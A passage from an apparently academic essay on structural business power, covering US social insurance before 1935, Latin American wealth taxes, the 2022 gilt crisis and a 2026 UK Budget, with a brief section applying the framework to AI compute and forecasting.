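Strange's argument is easier to test in the dollar case. If foreign banks had been able to manage without the Fed, or if investors had fled the dollar, she would have been wrong about American power in finance. Researchers also have records that are usually missing from studies of structural power: a partial list of applicants, the names of some that the Fed refused, and a transcript of the committee making its choice. They can still disagree about why Brazil succeeded and India failed, but they can base their arguments on these records.

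Haggart and Germain respond to the critics by modifying the framework. They give knowledge priority over the other structures and divide it in two. "Knowledge-regulation" is control over the creation, spread and use of knowledge, for instance through patents. "Knowledge-legitimation" is the ability to determine whose knowledge counts as expertise. They then propose four steps for research:

1. Find the bargains that set the rules in some area.
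2. Identify everyone with a stake in them, including those who had no say.
3. Assess each actor's influence and whose interests the rules serve.
4. Trace the effects on the other structures.

They sketch how this would work in finance, arguing that companies such as PayPal and Binance are writing the rules for new kinds of private money while governments struggle to regulate them.

The steps make Strange's approach easier to use, since two researchers who followed them would at least collect the same kinds of facts. They do not make structural power measurable, because the third step still requires a researcher to judge how much influence each actor has. Haggart and Germain give no scale for this judgment and do not say what result would show that an actor is powerless. They present their finance example as a roadmap, not as deep empirical research.

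### Applying the four structures to AI

Haggart and Germain say little about AI directly. They expect that understanding who has authority over knowledge will become more important as large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spread into all areas of society. They also think even rich states increasingly struggle to develop their economies without depending on access to the American economy and its technologies. States may also depend on AI through Strange's other structures.

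Computing capacity belongs mainly to the production structure. An observer would ask who decides which data centres to build, and who gets capacity when it is scarce. A government with several AI companies competing for its business could still be dependent if they all rent computers from the same supplier. The security structure also matters if one state can stop another from buying the necessary chips, much as the Allied navies controlled neutral trade.

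The history of the swap lines suggests that a record of access to AI models should include who requested access, who denied it, what conditions came with approval, and what those denied could use instead. The conditions matter even if nobody loses access. Mexico and the ECB both had swap lines in 2008, but Mexico needed permission each time it wanted to draw on its line.

Data centres and models need finance long before they earn anything, so lenders and investors help decide which ones get built. An AI company could therefore have a lot of power over its customers while depending heavily on its creditors.

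Authority over analysis is harder to observe. Haggart and Germain use José van Dijck's term "dataism" for the belief that digital data can objectively measure human behaviour. They argue that this belief favours programmers over economists, and private companies over government departments. A finance ministry that drops a tax because its forecast shows investment falling relies on someone's account of how investors behave. If the forecast came from a private AI system that the ministry's economists could not check, the company behind the system would influence which taxes the ministry dropped, even if the company had no opinion about tax.

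## American social insurance before 1935: measuring policies that were not adopted

Governments that drop a policy for fear of disinvestment rarely leave evidence as good as the Federal Reserve's 2008 transcripts. One of the fullest records comes from the United States before 1935, when the states adopted almost no social insurance (pensions, sick pay or unemployment pay funded by compulsory contributions). Hacker and Pierson used this record to argue that the states held back because they feared losing firms.

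### One hundred governments

Suppose that 100 governments could each make employers pay for unemployment insurance. Twenty do, and in two of those, firms close plants or move away. The observed rate of punishment is 10 per cent, which makes the danger look small. But the figures would be the same whether the other 80 held back out of fear or had never wanted the policy.

| | If the 80 were deterred | If the 80 never wanted it |
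|---|---|---|
| Governments that adopt it | 20 | 20 |
| Governments that lose firms | 2 | 2 |
| Observed punishment | 10% | 10% |
| Governments that would lose firms if all 100 adopted it | 62 | 10 |

The last row assumes that 60 of the 80 deterred governments were right to be afraid, and that the 80 uninterested ones would have fared like the 20. The governments that go ahead are probably those with the least to fear, perhaps because their main employers are mines, which cannot relocate. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the others. If deterrence worked perfectly, only governments in no danger would act, and the observed rate would be zero.

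Records of dropped proposals help because they show that somebody wanted the policy, though perhaps not a majority. Interviews can reveal why officials gave it up, but a politician may blame investors rather than admit to a change of mind.

A change in firms' ability to leave is more informative. If a new rule stops firms from escaping the cost by moving, deterred governments should adopt the policy and uninterested ones should still do nothing. Suppose 48 of the 80 governments now adopt it. Some may have been responding to a slump that made insurance popular everywhere, so a researcher also needs to look at places where firms could never leave. If a quarter of the governments that had held back in those places adopt the policy in the same years, about 20 of the 80 would probably have done so anyway, and the new rule accounts for the other 28. This assumes that the slump affected both groups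 equally.

### Forty-eight states in one market

Before the 1930s, the states made most social policy in the United States. The federal government encouraged goods, workers and investment to move freely among them, and the Supreme Court sharply limited its power over working conditions. A firm could therefore move to another state much more easily than to another country. If Ohio alone had required employers to contribute 3 per cent of wages to an unemployment fund, an Ohio factory with an annual payroll of $100,000 would have paid $3,000 a year that a rival in Indiana did not.

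Some legislators wanted such laws. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Committee on Economic Security to design the federal programme, and its *Social Security In America* lists an unemployment insurance bill in Massachusetts in 1916 and another in Wisconsin in 1921. Supporters of the Wisconsin bill reintroduced it in every legislature for ten years. Bills also failed in Connecticut, Minnesota and New York. Only Wisconsin passed a law before 1935, around the start of 1932, and it did not take effect until July 1934. The Committee gave several reasons why so few laws passed, but thought the most important was the states' fear of putting their own employers at a disadvantage.

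Hacker and Pierson looked for evidence that such a fear affected policy. If it did, the states should have passed social laws that cost employers little and rejected the expensive ones, which is roughly what happened.

| Policy | Cost to employers | Record in the states |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for accidents at work | Acceptable, since it replaced unpredictable lawsuits | Spread rapidly from 1910 |
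| Limits on women's working hours | Low for most | 41 states by 1921 |
| Minimum wages for women | High in industrial states | 15 states, mostly without much industry |
| Old-age pensions for the poor | Low as enacted, with each county free to opt out | Six states by 1929, with about 1,000 recipients in the whole country |
| Health, unemployment and old-age insurance | High | No state before 1929 |

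Lobbying could have produced the same pattern. Employers fought many of these bills openly, and industrial states presumably had the best-organised employers as well as the most factories to lose. Unions in several of these states also opposed minimum wages. State courts struck down some laws, but Hacker and Pierson cite research showing that they eventually allowed most reforms.

The states' other spending at least rules out a general dislike of government as the explanation. Between 1902 and 1927, state and local spending on schools and roads rose from $475 million to more than $4.3 billion a year, while the share of spending that went to public welfare fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent. This pattern is consistent with states' fear of losing firms, since schools and roads attract them, but also with voters wanting roads and having little interest in the poor.

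Geographic differences are more helpful evidence. Reform was easier on the Pacific coast, which was then far from the main industrial regions, and legislatures often exempted industries that faced strong competition from other states. Montana, which had hardly any industry, was the only state where most counties adopted optional old-age pensions before 1929. It is the real example of a government that acts because it has little to fear from losing investment.

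The most persuasive evidence that competition between states held back social insurance is that reformers kept trying to get the states to act together. They drafted model laws for several legislatures to pass at once and negotiated interstate compacts, although 22 legislatures met for no more than sixty days every two years and southern states hoping to attract factories had little reason to join. A compact would have helped if the obstacle was competition from neighboring states. It would have been no use to a state that did not want social insurance, and it would have done little about employers' influence in their own state capital. This evidence is limited because committed reformers did much of the work, and their persistence cannot show how many ordinary legislators agreed with them.

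### What changed in 1935

Unemployment reached a third of the workforce by 1933. The 1932 elections gave Roosevelt's Democrats majorities of 311 to 116 in the House and 60 to 35 in the Senate. Social policy moved to Washington, where a law could bind employers in every state at once.

Hacker and Pierson argue that the move to Washington sharply reduced the structural power of business. They add that private investment had already collapsed, which made an investment strike less frightening. This second point is doubtful because, as they partly concede, a government in a slump also has more reason to court investors. The move to Washington is the better explanation because it removed the advantage of relocating to another state, regardless of economic conditions.

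The Social Security Act of 1935 created a compulsory national system of old-age insurance. It left the states to pass their own unemployment insurance laws but gave them a financial reason to do so. Employers of eight or more people owed a federal payroll tax, which rose to 3 per cent in 1938 after lower rates in the first two years. They could subtract what they paid into an approved state unemployment fund, up to 90 per cent of the tax.

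A factory with a payroll of $100,000 therefore owed $3,000. In a state without an unemployment law, it paid all of this to the federal government. In a state with one, it might pay $2,700 into the state fund and $300 to the federal government. The total was the same, so the factory no longer saved money by moving to a state without the law.

The states responded quickly. In *Steward Machine Co. vs. Davis*, the Supreme Court opinion that upheld the tax, Cardozo (1937) listed the state laws passed by May 1937. Four states had followed Wisconsin in 1935, just before the federal Act, when its passage was already likely. Two more passed laws later that year, then 28 in 1936 and eight in the first months of 1937, bringing the total to 43 of the 48 states. Cardozo wrote that many of them had earlier "held back through alarm" at the thought of competing with neighbours that had no such tax.

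The Act removed a disadvantage for states that wanted unemployment insurance, but it also gave even indifferent legislatures a reason to adopt it. If a state did nothing, its employers now sent $3,000 to Washington and its own workers got no unemployment benefits in return. The 38 states that passed laws had therefore not necessarily wanted unemployment insurance all along. A federal tax credit can evidently put pressure on states that never wanted the policy. Cardozo mentions a federal estate tax that worked similarly, with a credit of up to 80 per cent for state inheritance taxes. It led 36 states to change their laws, and Florida, which had abolished inheritance taxes to attract wealthy residents, went to court against it.

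Cardozo also had a reason to emphasise the states' fear. The Alabama company challenging the tax argued that Congress had coerced the states, and it was convenient to answer that fear had kept the states from acting until Congress enabled them to. The Committee on Economic Security was defending a tax that it had recommended. Neither was necessarily wrong, and Hacker and Pierson found state commissions giving the same explanation well before 1935. A compact that equalised costs without a federal reward would have tested that explanation better, but the reformers never got one.

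### Whether employers wanted the Act

Hacker and Pierson's account requires that most employers disliked social insurance. If employers secretly favoured it, the states had misjudged them. The final votes in Congress on the Social Security Act suggest that hardly anyone opposed it. The Social Security Administration's *1935 Congressional Debates on Social Security* records votes of 372 to 33 in the House on 19 April and 77 to 6 in the Senate on 19 June. Roosevelt signed the Act on 14 August.

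Just before the House approved the bill, however, it voted on a motion to remove both old-age and unemployment insurance. According to Breslauer and Morton (2025), in *Social Security*, the motion failed by 149 to 253, with 95 Republicans in favour and one against. About 80 Republicans then voted for the bill with the insurance still in it. They still opposed the insurance, but the motion to remove it had failed and few of them wanted to vote against help for the elderly.

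Employers may have behaved similarly. The political scientist Peter Swenson argued that prominent executives had signalled which reforms business would accept, and that Roosevelt's advisers designed the Act to win employers' support after it passed. Hacker and Pierson reply that such support mostly reflected employers' weakness. Marion Folsom, an executive at the camera company Eastman Kodak who favoured the programme, thought that only about 5 per cent of employers wanted anything like it. Robert Lund, the chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, complained privately in October 1934 that business leaders advising the government were inclined to support "something which they themselves don't believe in".

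Employers' specific requests also failed. Employers on the government's advisory council wanted workers to contribute to unemployment insurance and the federal government to pay for it through grants to the states, but they got neither. A larger group of employers backed an amendment by Senator Bennett Champ Clark that would have let firms with their own pension plans leave the national old-age system. The Senate adopted it by 51 to 35, but the House rejected it, and the final Act left it out.

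The amendment's later history shows why historians should be careful with opinions expressed after a law has passed. The Social Security Administration's *The Clark Amendment* recounts that Walter Forster, the insurance broker behind it, had expected the Act to ruin his private pension business. By the following spring he no longer wanted the exemption, because the Act had got everybody thinking about pensions. Many employers also found they could count the public pension towards what they had promised their own workers. In a 1939 survey by the magazine *Fortune*, only 17.3 per cent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although another 57.9 per cent wanted to change it. A historian who started from that survey could easily conclude, wrongly, that business had asked for the Act.

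Employers' silence was just as hard to interpret. Allen Treadway, the Republican who proposed removing the insurance programmes, told the House he was disgusted that business had not stated its case to Congress. Some employers kept quiet because they thought open opposition to a popular programme would be imprudent.

On the whole, Hacker and Pierson have the stronger argument. Swenson is right that officials thought about how business would react. The Treasury worried that the proposals would alarm investors, and the government phased in the payroll taxes partly for that reason, so moving the decision to Washington weakened the constraint without ending it. But Edwin Witte, who directed the Committee's work, thought Congress would probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not", which suggests he was not designing the law to please employers. *Yes, and Comparative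 Analysis Too* (Swenson 2005) responded by calling for comparison with other countries, starting with the German insurance laws of the 1880s. That is sensible, since both sides have found support in the same American archives.

### Taxing the rich in Latin America

The political scientist Tasha Fairfield applied the distinction between structural and instrumental power to taxes on wealthy people and businesses in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia. Fairfield (2016) observes in *Structural Power in Latin America* that the region combines extreme inequality with light taxes on income and wealth, even though most voters would seem to gain from heavier ones. This makes it a natural place to study policies that were not adopted. Fairfield followed individual proposals and interviewed people involved in making them, and so could ask whether officials expected each tax to reduce investment or whether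 something else had stopped them.

*Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (Fairfield 2015) found that business in Chile often kept large tax increases off the agenda through instrumental power, including its unity and its ties to right-wing parties. A government may therefore drop a tax it wants because it expects to be defeated in parliament, not because it expects investment to fall. The example of 100 governments left out this possibility.

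Chile's government eventually proposed a major reform in 2014, which would raise the tax on company profits from 20 to 25 per cent and end a rule that let owners postpone personal tax on profits they left in the firm. The old rule resembled the tax in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, which spares profits that owners reinvest, so opponents could reasonably argue that ending it would discourage investment. Congress passed a compromise that raised company taxes but let many owners keep postponing some of their personal tax. Fairfield's *Structural power in comparative political economy* (2015) uses the reform to show that elections and especially popular mobilisation can counteract business power. Students had been holding mass protests for free education since 2011, and the new revenue was meant largely for schools and universities.

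Business was weaker in Argentina, and governments there passed significant tax reforms, though finance and agriculture sometimes defended themselves successfully. In 2008 the government tried to make export taxes on soybeans rise with the world price. Farmers blocked roads for months, the Senate tied, and the vice-president cast the deciding vote against the government. The farmers could not move their land abroad, but they won through highly visible protests. In Bolivia, by contrast, Congress added a 32 per cent tax on oil and gas production to existing royalties of 18 per cent in 2005, after mass protests. The gas companies could still have withheld new investment, but politicians had more immediate reason to fear the protesters.

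The American adoption figures don't show why officials held back. Fairfield's method addresses that question directly, but it depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, and it works best for proposals that got far enough for several people to know about them. Any method is unlikely to detect an idea that a minister quickly dismissed in private.

### Power or luck

Even if fear of disinvestment did stop the states, it is debatable whether employers had power over them. The philosopher Brian Barry (1980), in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?*, distinguished how often people get what they want from how much difference they make by trying:

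success = luck + decisiveness

Luck here is the probability of getting the outcome one wants without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose a legislature would reject unemployment insurance 90 per cent of the time if employers did nothing and 95 per cent of the time if they lobbied. If employers lobby, their probability of success is 0.95, of which 0.90 is luck and 0.05 is decisiveness.

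The political scientist Keith Dowding built on this to argue that capitalists are often "systematically lucky". Politicians want growth because they want to be re-elected, and capitalists benefit from that growth without doing anything to influence the politicians. The luck is systematic because it comes from capitalists' position in society and lasts as long as the position does. Dowding thinks calling this luck power confuses benefiting from a decision with influencing it.

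One reply is that employers' luck depended on what they would have done. A farmer who gets rain is lucky because the rain has nothing to do with the farmer, but the legislature rejected the insurance because it expected employers to move, and they could have moved. Dowding can answer that no single employer would have moved in order to change the law, and that thousands of employers deciding separately are not an actor that can have power. If Lindblom's mechanism is as automatic as he said, this answer is quite strong, and the remaining disagreement is largely about the word "power".

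Andrew Hindmoor and Josh McGeechan make a more useful reply in *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power* (2013). They accept that business can get what it wants without trying, but point out that it may have tried hard to get into that position. Researchers should therefore look beyond the individual policy and ask whether firms acted to create or protect the arrangement that made them lucky.

Before the Depression, American employers accepted many state limits on women's working hours but fought national ones, because they feared these would lead to further federal laws. In 1935, southern employers wanted the Social Security Act to be as decentralised as possible, partly to keep the low wages that attracted firms to the South. Their representatives in Congress won the states more freedom over unemployment insurance. Congress also excluded farm and domestic workers from the insurance programmes,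 which left out three-fifths of Black workers.

The distinction also affects which remedies would work. If Ohio legislators were mainly worried about losing business to Indiana, stricter lobbying rules would have done little for the state's unemployed workers. A federal tax that applied in both states removed that worry, and no one had to decide whether Ohio's employers had been powerful or lucky.

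## Bond markets and British budgets in 2022 and 2026

An Ohio factory owner might have taken years to move to Indiana, and historians could still argue about why. Investors in government bonds can respond to a policy within minutes, and anyone can see their response in bond prices, which makes disinvestment much easier to observe. Identifying the policies that a government gave up because it expected a bad response remains a problem.

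A government that spends more than it collects borrows the difference by selling bonds, which in Britain are called gilts. Most gilts pay fixed interest every year and return the sum borrowed at the end, perhaps after 30 years. Until then, their owners can sell them to other investors. The yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, and because the payments are fixed, a lower price means a higher yield. For example, a gilt with a single payment of £100 due in 20 years costs about £46 when the yield is 4 per cent and £38 when it is 5 per cent.

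When yields rise, the government has to pay the higher rate on new gilts, while the interest on fixed-rate gilts it has already sold stays the same. If it sells £300 billion of gilts a year, many to replace those that have fallen due, a rise of one percentage point adds £3 billion to the annual interest bill after one year and £15 billion after five. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's independent official forecaster, similarly estimates in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) that a one-point rise in interest rates would eventually cost the government £16 billion a year.

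### September and October 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022, having promised to cut taxes. On 22 September the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 2.25 per cent and confirmed that it would start selling some of its gilts. The next morning Truss's chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year in what became known as the mini-budget. The measures included cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax and abolishing the top rate of income tax. He did not explain how the government would pay for the cuts, and he published no OBR forecast.

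Gilt prices fell the same day. On Sunday Kwarteng told the BBC that there was more to come, and on Monday the pound dropped to a record low against the dollar. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from below 4 per cent before the announcement to above 5 per cent by Wednesday morning.

The Bank was immediately worried about funds that had bought gilts with borrowed money on behalf of pension schemes. Wolf Street's *Bank of England explains why intervention wasn't pivot to QE* (2022) quotes a letter from Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor, saying that on Tuesday evening it had seemed likely that some of these funds would have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to them would then probably have sold the gilts they held as security, driving prices down further. Bank staff worked overnight on a plan to buy gilts. They announced it at 11 a.m. on Wednesday 28 September, and the 30-year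 yield fell by more than a percentage point. The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day until 14 October but bought only about £19 billion in total.

Ministers reversed most of the tax cuts in stages. Many Conservative MPs had opposed abolishing the top rate of income tax, and on 3 October Kwarteng restored it. Yields climbed again the following week. On 11 October the Bank extended its purchases to inflation-linked gilts, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, told pension funds that they had three days left to prepare for the end of the purchases. On 14 October, the last day of the purchases, Truss dismissed Kwarteng and reinstated the rise in company tax. The new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the other tax cuts on 17 October. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

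The Bank chose its end date for financial reasons, since a deadline gave pension schemes an incentive to find money quickly. But ministers also had to consider what would happen to gilts the following Monday, once the Bank had stopped buying. Like the Federal Reserve in 2008, the Bank asked an elected government for nothing but still influenced what it could afford to do.

### Forced selling by pension funds

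Many of the gilts sold that week belonged to funds that sold for reasons other than their opinion of the tax cuts. This complicates the usual account of these weeks, in which investors judged the cuts to be reckless and made the government withdraw them.

Many British companies have promised their workers pensions that the company's scheme must pay for decades. If interest rates fall, the scheme needs more money today to cover those payments. It can protect itself by holding long-dated gilts, which gain value when rates fall. Schemes that wanted more gilts than they could afford invested through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed money to buy gilts.

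*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives the example of a pension scheme with £100 that puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys gilts worth £150. If gilts fall by 20 per cent, the fund's holdings are worth £120, the same as its debt. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere and could easily rescue the fund, but its trustees may have to approve the transfer, and the lenders want more security at once. The fund therefore sells gilts, which lowers their price and puts other funds in the same position. The IMF adds that some schemes and funds had not set aside enough cash despite ten months of rising long-term interest rates.

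The pension schemes' finances improved overall, because higher yields reduced the cost of their future pensions by more than they reduced the value of their assets. Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis* reports that three firms made 70 per cent of the LDI sector's gilt sales during the worst of the crisis.

The full version of the research, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker's *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), estimates how much this selling mattered. Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that were popular with LDI funds with less popular ones that matured at nearly the same time, using prices from the same hour of trading. The mini-budget should have affected both kinds equally, so forced selling was probably the reason for any further fall in the popular ones. On their most cautious estimate, forced selling had lowered the price of the popular gilts by an extra 6.87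 per cent at the worst point, and this gap had disappeared by the end of October. They calculate that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in long-dated gilts, and that fiscal policy was likely responsible for the rest.

The estimate for forced selling is more reliable than the one for fiscal policy. Pinter and colleagues estimated the effect of forced selling from the gap between similar gilts, but got the fiscal share by subtraction. The fiscal share therefore includes the effect of anything else that lowered all gilt prices that week, possibly the Bank's plan to sell its own holdings. Forced selling may also have lowered the prices of the gilts used for comparison, in which case it caused more than half of the fall.

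This weakens the claim that a yield of 5 per cent reflected investors' judgement of Truss, but the claim is still partly right. The funds started selling because prices had already fallen. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that Cunliffe told a parliamentary committee that yields rose after the mini-budget, first on gilts of every length and then particularly on the longest ones, which pension funds and insurers dominate. This order suggests that investors in general pushed gilt prices down and the LDI funds then made the fall much worse. If pension schemes had borrowed less, the same tax cuts might have raised yields only half as much, and Truss might have kept more of the cuts.

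It probably made little difference to ministers at the time whether the sellers disapproved of the tax cuts or had to repay a loan, because the yields were the same. The forced sales were even more automatic than the disinvestment Lindblom described, in which a manager at least calculates that a new warehouse would not be profitable.

### The autumn of 2026

Four years later, a Labour government prepared its Budget with this episode in mind. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. A month earlier, Dunn (2026) had written in *Andy Burnham has made a fragile peace with the bond markets* that he would have to reconcile his promises to voters with investors' expectations. Gilt yields rose to 4.97 per cent after Burnham's first speech in office on 20 July (Young 2026, *Borrowing costs rise as Burnham vows biggest shake-up in 40 years*). John Healey replaced Rachel Reeves as chancellor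 at about the same time. By early September, Weldon (2026) was arguing in *The people who really run Britain's fiscal policy* that Burnham would soon find the bond market was in charge.

Yields then rose sharply. On 10 September, as conflict in the Middle East pushed oil above $100 a barrel, the ten-year yield rose 0.1 percentage points to 5.3 per cent and the 30-year yield approached 6 per cent, its highest since 1998. In *Surge in borrowing costs could force Healey to deliver 'emergency Budget'*, Hunt (2026) quotes an analyst, Kathleen Brooks, who accepted that the cause was global but thought British yields were rising faster than others because investors saw a particular risk in British debt.

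The OBR's figures support this only in part. Between the end of February and 20 October, ten-year yields rose in every G7 country. The British increase, about 1¼ points, was within the range of the others, so investors' opinion of Burnham can explain little of it. But British interest rates have been among the highest in the G7 since 2022. The OBR lists higher inflation, a larger increase in debt and a change in who buys gilts as likely causes. Traditional company pension schemes are declining and the Bank is reducing its holdings, so the government relies more on foreign investors, who are quicker to demand a higher yield. It therefore depends more on their opinion than it did when pension schemes bought gilts almost regardless of the yield.

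The higher yields affected the Budget through the forecast. Under the government's main fiscal rule, tax revenue and other income must cover day-to-day spending in 2029–30. The amount by which the forecast meets this rule, called headroom, was £23.6 billion in March, according to Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026). For its new forecast, the OBR used yields from the five working days to 15 September, when they were close to their peak, and sent the results to Healey on 18 September.

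Six days later Lyon (2026), in *Healey plan to slash headroom would 'not be received well'*, reported that Healey was considering a smaller margin to limit tax rises. Investors warned against it. David Zahn of the fund manager Franklin Templeton said they would wonder whether this was a single adjustment or "the start of further fiscal loosening".

In the Budget of 28 October, Healey left headroom of £15 billion. He funded help with the cost of living by taxing banks, savers and landlords, and put off large decisions on defence and welfare. Yields fell that day by 0.02 percentage points on ten-year gilts and 0.06 on 30-year gilts (Norman, 2026, *Healey avoids bond market backlash with 'placeholder Budget'*). Investment Week's *M&G Investments' Andrew Chorlton* (2026) describes investors wondering beforehand whether the Budget could be a "do no harm" event, and concludes that they got what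 they wanted.

### Why Healey was cautious

On the one point where bond investors had given Healey a specific warning, he did roughly what they had warned against. This makes it harder to attribute his Budget's caution to fear of them. Such fear may have stopped him from cutting headroom further, perhaps to £5 billion, but there is no public evidence that he wanted to.

HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) explains that higher debt interest more than accounts for the fall in the margin since the spring, and that the government chose to absorb this cost rather than introduce broad-based tax rises. So the smaller margin also did not come from a decision to spend more in 2029–30. The higher debt interest is not an anticipated reaction, because an oil shock that raises interest rates everywhere leaves a government with less money for other things even if investors have no opinion of its plans.

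Several other explanations fit the Budget at least as well. Labour had promised not to raise income tax, national insurance or VAT, which ruled out the easiest ways to rebuild the margin. Freedman (2026), in *The icebergs ahead*, thinks the Budget was deliberately dull because Labour had built a decent poll lead by avoiding drama and making small gestures on the cost of living, and wanted to continue. On this view, Healey might have written much the same Budget if yields had been 3 per cent.

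The fiscal rule may also have constrained him independently of investors. Thomas (2026), in *The next Prime Minister can change the conversation on the fiscal rules*, complains that British politicians have been obsessed with the OBR since Truss's fall and treat it as "judge, jury and executioner".

| Year | Direct effect of new measures on borrowing (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2026–27 | +8 |
| 2027–28 | +4 |
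| 2028–29 | +0.4 |
| 2029–30 | −4 |
| 2030–31 | −5 |
| 2031–32 | −12 |

The measures start to reduce borrowing in the year to which the rule applies. A chancellor who cared only about meeting the rule would choose this timing, and so would one who cared about votes, because the next general election is due by August 2029, before most of the tightening. Investors who doubted the government's discipline would presumably have preferred some of the tightening earlier. The OBR points out that since 2022 governments have repeatedly postponed their plans to borrow less.

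However, chancellors keep to fiscal rules partly to reassure bond investors, and Truss had shown what could happen when a government bypassed the OBR. If the fiscal rule stopped Healey from spending more, investors may have influenced the Budget through a commitment made before he took office. Hindmoor and McGeechan recommend looking for this kind of earlier influence. But the rule also helps ministers refuse requests from colleagues, which they might want even if the government didn't borrow.

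As with the missing social insurance laws before 1935, the case for an anticipated reaction depends on what officials wanted and feared. The Budget's timetable indicates where to look for evidence of this. The Treasury sent the OBR a first package of measures on 25 September, the day after the investors' warnings appeared in the press. It sent a version with all the measures that could affect the economic forecast on 9 October, and made its final decisions on 20 October. Comparing these versions would show what Healey dropped or reduced, and internal advice might explain why. It would be strong evidence if a note had estimated how an earlier increase in defence spending would affect gilt yields and the increase had then been removed from the package. The evidence would be stronger if Healey had put the spending back after yields fell.

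Even these papers could leave out a good deal, because Healey had been in office for two months before the first package went to the OBR and had plenty of time to reject ideas before anyone costed them.

In April 2025 US President Donald Trump gave the kind of explanation that is missing in Healey's case. On 2 April he had announced high tariffs on imports from most countries. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about 4 per cent to about 4.5 per cent over the following days, although frightened investors usually buy these bonds, which lowers the yield. On 9 April, hours after the higher tariff rates took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy".

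This testimony is unusually direct, but it does not settle why Trump paused the tariffs. Share prices had also fallen steeply, business leaders and Republican senators had been asking him to retreat, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the pause had been the plan all along. Trump also kept a 10 per cent tariff on most imports and raised the rate on China. As in Britain in 2022, some of those selling bonds may have been investors who had borrowed to buy them and had to reduce their debts. In any case, Trump was responding to a rise in yields that had already happened, so this episode resembles Kwarteng's reversals more than Healey's Budget.

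### Which policies bond investors watch

A government that depends on lenders still has choices, but how much choice it has depends on what the lenders care about. The political scientist Layna Mosley interviewed and surveyed professional investors in the late 1990s and compared interest rates across rich democracies. In *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003), she found that investors in these countries' bonds paid close attention to a few broad indicators, mainly inflation and the government deficit, and much less to how a government raised or spent its money. When they lent to poorer countries, where they had more reason to worry about default, they examined a much wider range of policies.

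Mosley's finding helps to explain why investors turned against Truss. The employers Lindblom describes would have welcomed her plans to cut taxes on companies and high earners. But a bondholder gains nothing from a lower tax on company profits if the government has to borrow to pay for it. Business and bond investors can therefore make conflicting demands on a government, so treating "capital" as a single interest is misleading.

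The 2026 Budget also fits. Healey taxed banks and landlords to help households with their bills, and yields fell slightly. The investors who had spoken to the press in September were worried about the size of the margin, and in principle Healey could have satisfied them either by taxing the rich or by cutting benefits. Przeworski and Wallerstein's static result leaves a government similar freedom, except that in the British case the tax and spending totals have to add up.

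Mosley studied a period when rich countries seemed very unlikely to default. British public debt has since grown from 38 per cent of GDP in 2006 to 93 per cent in 2026. Investors who start to doubt that they will be repaid have reason to look at more than the deficit. They may ask whether a planned tax will raise the expected revenue, or whether a government with rebellious MPs can make the cuts it has promised. Zahn's question about further loosening was already partly about the government's intentions. The room for manoeuvre that Mosley found may therefore shrink when a government most needs it.

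### What an event study can identify

Economists often measure investors' reactions with an event study. They compare yields shortly before and shortly after an announcement, and attribute the difference to the news. The shorter the interval, the less likely it is that something else moved the price. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

change in yield = effect per £1 billion × (announced borrowing − expected borrowing).

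An accident in November 2025 provided a nearly ideal test of how investors respond to headroom. *Budget 25* (Brusnahan, 2025) reports that the OBR released its forecast by mistake before Reeves had delivered her Budget speech. Headroom was £22 billion, while investors had expected £15 billion. According to AllMind AI's *UK Expands Fiscal Buffer, OBR Says in Shock Release*, yields dipped briefly before later headlines reversed the move. The initial dip is fairly good evidence that investors value headroom. The reversal is harder to interpret because it followed a mixture of news about taxes, growth and politics.

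In October 2026 headroom was indeed £15 billion, and yields hardly moved. Norman's newspaper, City AM, had already reported that Healey was expected to leave that amount, so investors learned little from the announcement. They may have reacted in September, when the plan to reduce headroom became public, but oil prices and inflation fears were moving yields at the same time. Comparing gilts with German or American bonds would remove some of the global influences, but not those that affect Britain more than other countries, such as the price of imported gas.

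Expectations can make an event study understate a policy's effect even if the timing is perfect. Suppose £20 billion of extra borrowing would raise yields by 0.2 percentage points, and investors think there is an even chance of it. Yields will already have risen by about 0.1 points before the Budget. If the chancellor announces the borrowing, they rise by another 0.1, and the study measures only half the true effect. If he decides against it, yields fall by 0.1, which looks like investors' approval of the Budget even though it changed nothing.

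The method also cannot show why people sold. A researcher using it on the days after the mini-budget would have attributed the entire rise in yields to the tax cuts, even though half or more of it came from selling by LDI funds. Pinter and colleagues could separate the two effects only because they had records of almost every trade in gilts and knew which gilts the funds had held beforehand. A jump in yields also doesn't show what the policy cost the government, because the government pays the higher rate only on the bonds it sells while yields stay high.

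An event study measures how investors react to the announcement or rumour of a policy, so it can't measure how a government adjusts its policies to suit investors. If Healey gave up a larger defence budget in August without telling anyone outside the Treasury, investors had nothing to react to, and that month's yields don't reflect his decision.

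## The bank rescues of 2008

The bank rescues of October 2008 left better evidence than the British Budget of 2026. Within about two weeks, governments in America and Europe offered their banks money on published terms, and some banks turned it down. Political scientists have used these refusals to work out which banks had power over their governments and why.

### Guarantees and capital injections

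A bank takes deposits and short-term loans, which people can withdraw quickly, and lends most of the money for years. It cannot repay everybody at once, so anyone who suspects trouble has a reason to take their money out early. If a large bank runs out of cash, its customers cannot pay wages or suppliers, even when their own businesses are sound. Lenders also stop lending to other banks that may have lent to it, because they cannot tell how much those banks stand to lose. Companies then cannot renew their overdrafts. All this can happen much faster than the slump over several years that worries the officials in Lindblom's account. On 7 October 2008 the chairman of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) told Alistair Darling, the British chancellor, that the bank could last only a few more hours.

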